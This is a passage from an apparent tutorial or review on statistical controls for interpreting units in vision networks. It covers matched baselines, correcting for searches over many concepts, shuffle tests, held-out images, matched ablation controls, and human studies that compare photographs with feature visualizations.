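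In their own test, participants study the images that most strongly activate a feature, with heatmaps, and then click where they expect it to respond in one new photograph, so they cannot answer by ruling out a second image. Clicking a spot with the average heatmap value scores 50, and clicking the peak scores 100. Across six vision transformers and 377 participants in this and a related naming task, median scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a supervised network.

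These results show that people can often predict a feature's location on images they haven't seen, which a contact sheet can't establish. They apply to the features that mattered most to the networks' predictions, not to a random sample. A score of 50 may also be too low a baseline, since someone could beat it by clicking on the main object without understanding the feature. Showing some participants the explanation of a different feature would measure how much this strategy raises scores.

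## Choosing baselines for a unit's score

A useful baseline could get the same score as the unit for a less interesting reason, so the right baseline depends on the claim being made about the unit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of statistical practice in the field, warns of mismatches between what researchers measure and what they claim, such as decoding a concept from a layer and reporting that the network computes it. A baseline can also fail to test the claim. If channel 87, the hypothetical "dog unit", has a higher IoU with dogs than any unit in an untrained network, that is no evidence that it affects the "poodle" score.

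| Claim about channel 87 | Baseline | What a similar score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to the dog's head in this photograph | The channel's own enlarged activation map | The more elaborate map adds nothing |
| | A map that is brightest in the centre | Dogs are usually in the middle of the picture |
| | The map of another channel active on the same photograph | The map shows the dog but is not specific to channel 87 |
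| It detects dogs | The same search with shuffled labels | The match could be luck |
| | Random directions in the same layer | The channel is no better than an arbitrary mixture of channels |
| | An untrained network | The match does not depend on training |
| It affects the "poodle" score | Removal of other channels that are equally active on poodles | Any disturbance of that size does as much damage |

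The centre-weighted map can be a fixed blob, like the one in Mahendran and Vedaldi's segmentation test. A stricter version averages channel 87's maps over other photographs. This average reflects where the channel usually responds but not what is in this photograph.

Each control for a concept claim preserves something different. Shuffling the labels breaks every link between them and the images. An untrained network still receives the photographs, so a random filter that favours green can match "grass". Random directions in the trained layer keep everything the layer has learned. If channel 87's score for "dog" beats those from the shuffled labels and the untrained network but not those from the random directions, the layer may well contain information about dogs, but there is no reason to single out channel 87.

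### The best of a thousand concepts

In a 2009 neuroscience experiment, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Anyone who searches a long list of concepts for a unit's best label can make the same mistake.

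Suppose a probing dataset has 10,000 images, a unit is active on 100 of them, and a concept is present in 200. If the two are unrelated, each active image has a 2% chance of showing the concept, so the expected overlap is 2 images. The union is then 298 images and the IoU is 0.007. The chance of an overlap of exactly $k$ images is

$$P(k)=\binom{200}{k}\binom{9800}{100-k}\Big/\binom{10000}{100}$$

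Now suppose the researcher tries 1,000 unrelated concepts of this size, each independent of the others, and keeps the best:

| Overlap (images) | IoU | Chance that one given concept does this well | Chance that the best of 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 | 60% | Almost certain |
| 6 | 0.020 | 1.5% | Almost certain |
| 8 | 0.027 | 0.09% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.003% | 3% |
| 30 | 0.111 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

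An overlap of 8 would be strong evidence for a concept the researcher had named in advance, but it is about what luck would produce as the best match among 1,000 concepts. In a layer of 512 units, luck alone would give nearly 300 units a label that good, and about 15 would reach an overlap of 10. An overlap of 30 is far more than luck would produce, but the concept is still a poor label because 70 of the unit's 100 active images lack it.

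The control has to repeat the whole search. Comparing the winning concept with a shuffled copy of that one concept would give a baseline of 0.007, when the right figure is about 0.027. A simple method is to shuffle the unit's activations among the images, search for the best concept again, record its score, and repeat this many times. Shuffling preserves the number of images that activate the unit, the frequency of every concept, and the relations between concepts. These relations matter because "dog", "animal" and "fur" occur together, so they give the search fewer independent chances than three unrelated concepts would.

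If the real score beats the scores from all $B$ shuffles, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, 20 shuffles are enough to get below 0.05. Claims about all 512 units need a stricter cut-off. Dividing 0.05 by 512 gives about 0.0001, and reaching that takes more than 10,000 shuffles.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a correction without shuffling. They treat naming a unit as machine learning in reverse: training looks for a network that fits given labels, and naming looks for a label that fits a given unit. They can then use a standard result about searches. With probability $1-\delta$, the measured IoU of every concept on the list lies within

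$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of its true value, where $|C|$ is the number of concepts and $m$ is the number of images in the union for the concept in question.

For an overlap of 30, $m$ is 270. With 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, $r$ is 0.14, which is larger than the IoU of 0.111. The bound is very conservative because it must hold for every possible pattern of activity, so shuffling is the better test of whether a match is luck. But the formula is useful for planning. Reducing $r$ to 0.02 would require a union of about 13,000 images, which at these frequencies means a probing dataset of nearly half a million. Increasing the number of concepts from 1,000 to a million raises $r$ only from 0.14 to 0.18.

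In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy converged to its true value faster than the four other metrics tested, for both common and rare concepts. That is a poor reason to choose accuracy, because it barely changes when a rare concept has the wrong labels. Yan and colleagues also resample the probing dataset and repeat the search each time to get a set of plausible labels for a unit. If the set for channel 87 contained "dog", "wolf" and "fur", the data would not justify labeling the channel only "dog".

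### Equally active controls and new images

Chance overlap depends heavily on how often a unit is active. If a unit is active on a share $a$ of the images and an unrelated concept is present in a share $c$, the expected IoU is roughly

$$\frac{ac}{a+c-ac}$$

For $a=0.01$ and $c=0.02$ this gives 0.007, as before. If the unit and the concept are both ten times as common, it gives 0.071. An IoU of 0.07 is therefore about ten times the chance level for the rare pair but no better than chance for the common one.

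A control should be active on as many images as the unit it is compared with. Otherwise, an untrained unit that responds to half the dataset might get a high score just because it is active so often, and make a good trained unit look bad. A control that is almost never active can score too low and make a poor trained unit look good. Network Dissection avoids the problem because its thresholds make every unit active at the same share of locations. Researchers who count any value above zero as active need to choose a separate threshold for the control or compare it only with units that are active about as often.

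A map that marks 40% of a photograph will, on average, overlap more by chance with a dog in the photograph than a map that marks 10%, so each map should mark the same number of pixels before anyone compares their IoUs.

Repeating the search corrects for luck in choosing the label, and testing the label on new images removes that luck directly. If the best of 1,000 unrelated concepts overlaps with the unit on 8 images, its expected overlap on another 10,000 images is back to 2. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating an explanation only on images that were not used to produce it. Bau and colleagues chose the best of 1,825 concepts for each unit in their scene classifier and reported that concept's IoU on the same images. Their airplane unit is better supported, because they tested it again on ImageNet.

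*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) confirmed labels for 20 neurons on one set of images, then tested them on the remaining 20% of images. For 19 of the 20 neurons, activations differed significantly between images that matched the label and images that did not. If all 20 labels had been meaningless, about one significant result would be expected at the 5% level. But even a label that is much too narrow could pass this test.

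Testing a unit on new images from the same source still leaves some errors undetected. If most dogs in the dataset wear a leash, a unit that responds to leashes will look like a dog unit on both the original and the new images.

### Removing a unit, and removing others like it

To test a unit's effect on the output, researchers ablate (remove) it, usually by setting it to zero, and measure the damage. The dispute over whether selective units matter began with *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018). In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less.

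Measuring the damage from removing a unit over all classes together can miss large effects on single classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* looked at single classes and found such effects. In a scene classifier, removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

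Each of these drops is the largest among 365 classes, so it also results from a search. Even a meaningless disturbance will hurt some class more than the rest. To account for this, the study removed random directions from the same layer and recorded the largest drop for each. Removing real units hurt the worst-affected class more than removing random directions did.

Its comparison of groups of units is less fair. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of units made almost no difference. The search for the most damaging units appears to have used the same validation images used to measure the damage, an advantage the random sets didn't have.

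Bau and colleagues ranked units on training images, then used new images to measure the damage from removing them. When they instead kept the 20 most important channels for ski resorts and removed the other 492, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell only from 81.4% to 77.7%. Across all 365 classes, removing the top 20 channels reduced this accuracy to 53.0% on average, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.6 points. The effect evidently depends on which channels are removed, not just how many.

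Random units are a common control, but they can differ from the unit under study in more than their role. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) removed channels from ResNet-50 at random or starting with the most class-selective. Random removal did more damage in the early and middle parts of the network at every stage of training, while removing selective channels did more in the last part. Random removal may have done more damage in the earlier parts because a highly selective channel is inactive on most images, so setting it to zero removes very little.

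*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), a study of language models, controls for the amount removed from a layer. It adds up the contributions of the features under study and measures the length of the resulting vector. Then it draws other features in random order until their combined contribution has nearly the same length. Removing either set takes about the same amount out of the layer, so a difference in damage reflects which features are missing.

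For a single channel, the controls should be other channels with similar average activation on the images used to measure the damage. Suppose channel 87 has an average activation of 4.0 on poodle photographs, and 20 other channels average between 3.5 and 4.5 on the same photographs. If removing channel 87 lowers poodle accuracy by 9 points and removing any of the others lowers it by 1 to 3, the effect is specific to channel 87. The controls should not be matched on average activation over the whole dataset, because many of them might then respond to cars or buildings but not to poodles, and removing those could hardly affect poodle accuracy.

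The value that replaces the unit also matters, as the fill value does in a masked image. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activation hurt the network's performance more than fixing it at zero. Many channels are zero at most locations, so a constant average may be a more unusual input for the next layer. The unit and its controls should at least get the same kind of replacement value.

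A small effect from ablation is harder to interpret than a large one, because other parts of the network can make up for the missing unit and leave the output unchanged even if the unit normally contributes to it. Removing several units together may reveal this compensation. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes one study that found no benefit of selectivity when units were removed one at a time but a mild benefit when they were removed cumulatively.

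The class hurt by removing a unit must also match the unit's label. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), removing a class-selective unit does not always hurt the class for which it is selective. If removing channel 87 mainly affected "tennis ball", the result would not support the label "dog".

### Photographs against synthetic images

Comparison methods can be surprisingly hard to beat. Feature visualization, which optimises a synthetic image to excite a unit as strongly as possible, was supposed to isolate what a unit responds to better than photographs can. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on channels of GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least, then had to choose which of two new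 photographs would activate it strongly.

The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with ordinary photographs, and close to 50% without any examples. They also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than others. With a single example image instead of 18, accuracy was 73% for a photograph and about 65% for a synthetic image.

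Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline. Without them, 82% accuracy with feature visualizations, against 50% by chance, would have looked like a success for the method. The task may have favored the photographs, since participants also judged photographs from the extremes of each channel's range. This advantage seems reasonable, because explanations of a classifier are mostly about how it handles photographs.

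A follow-up gave synthetic images a task that should have suited them better. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, covered a photograph with a grey or coloured square in two different places and asked which copy still activated the unit more. In photographs, dogs' eyes nearly always come with dogs' faces, whereas a synthetic image might show that only the eyes matter. Each of five groups had 50 participants:

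| Examples shown, or strategy followed | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67 |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67 |
| No examples | 60 |
| Always keep the main object visible | 63 |
| Always keep the more varied region visible | 63 |

The last two rows are fixed strategies that use no information about the unit. The synthetic images seem to provide a gain of 17 points over the nominal chance level of 50%, but the gain over the better strategies is about four points. These strategies, which come from the study's own design, are the right control because people who know nothing about a unit can still guess that it responds to the main object.

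*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first kind of test on nine networks and 767 units, with more than 130,000 responses. People answered correctly more often with photographs than with synthetic images on every network tested with both. With photographs, they were correct about 80% of the time for each network, and most differences between networks were not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

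For two of the networks, they also replaced the most extreme images in the question with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, but kept the example images the same. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic images it was close to guessing. Photographs are therefore the stronger baseline at the top of a unit's range, but a high score there does not mean that people understand how the unit responds in general.

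The 2023 study also shows how to report uncertainty. Its question was about networks, so it drew 84 units at random from each network and computed intervals by resampling units. For each network, 63 participants answered 40 questions each, giving 2,520 responses. At an accuracy of 80%, treating these responses as independent would give an interval of about ±1.6 points. But responses to the same unit tend to be alike. If the units' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval for the average is about ±3.2 points, twice as wide.

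Resampling images instead would show how precise one unit's score is. Neither interval accounts for the different units a second training run might produce. Ranadive and colleagues based their intervals on ten networks trained from different random starting points, which is the right choice for a claim about what this kind of training produces.

### Adapting methods that explain a class

Saliency, class activation maps, RISE and TCAV can all score worse than a new method for explaining units simply because they were used to explain something else. Suppose a photograph shows a dog beside a fire engine, and the network classifies it as "fire engine". A class activation map for that class should highlight the engine. If a new map of channel 87 overlapped more with the dog, that would only show that the older map was made for the class instead of the channel.

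For a fair comparison, each method should target channel 87. Saliency and RISE can use the channel's activation instead of the class score, and the channel's activation map replaces the class activation map. For TCAV, the channel's axis replaces the concept activation vector if the claim is about an effect. If the claim is about the concept, the axis and the vector are compared on how well they separate new images.

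Some comparisons are still unfair after the target is changed. A concept activation vector is trained on labelled examples of dogs and channel 87 is not, so the channel can be a good dog unit and still score lower than the vector. Random directions are the fairer control for the channel.

The two methods should also choose from the same number of candidates. If one searches 4,096 features and the other 512 channels, each search needs its own control, with 4,096 and 512 candidates respectively.

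If the claim is about a class, the original target, the class score, is correct. A method meant to show which regions matter to "poodle" should be compared with Grad-CAM and RISE for "poodle". Comparing it with channel 87's activation map would be unfair.

### What stricter controls cost

Most of these controls take little compute compared with training a network. Shuffled labels and random directions reuse stored activations. An untrained network requires another pass over the probing dataset for each set of random weights, but no training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests resetting only one block of layers, or using a checkpoint from partway through training, to find which part of training a result depends on.

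Ablation takes more compute because each removal needs its own run. Testing all 512 channels of a layer with 20 matched controls each would take 10,752 runs over the test images. It makes sense to test only the channels someone wants to make a claim about, and to share controls between channels with similar activity.

New images are hard to collect when a concept is rare. If 200 of 10,000 photographs show it, splitting the dataset leaves about 100 in each half, and the score on either half becomes less precise. Repeating the search on shuffled activations uses all the images, so it may be the better option for small datasets. If the scores are also corrected for many tests, some units with a real but weak match will no longer pass. That is acceptable for a published claim about a unit, but it would be too strict for someone only looking for units worth studying. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*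 explicitly exempts such exploratory work from its recommendations.

Tests with people are the most expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 US dollars, and each further group of participants, such as a control group that sees no examples, would add a similar amount. A random sample of units is enough to support a claim about the whole network, and the money is better spent on the control group than on more units.
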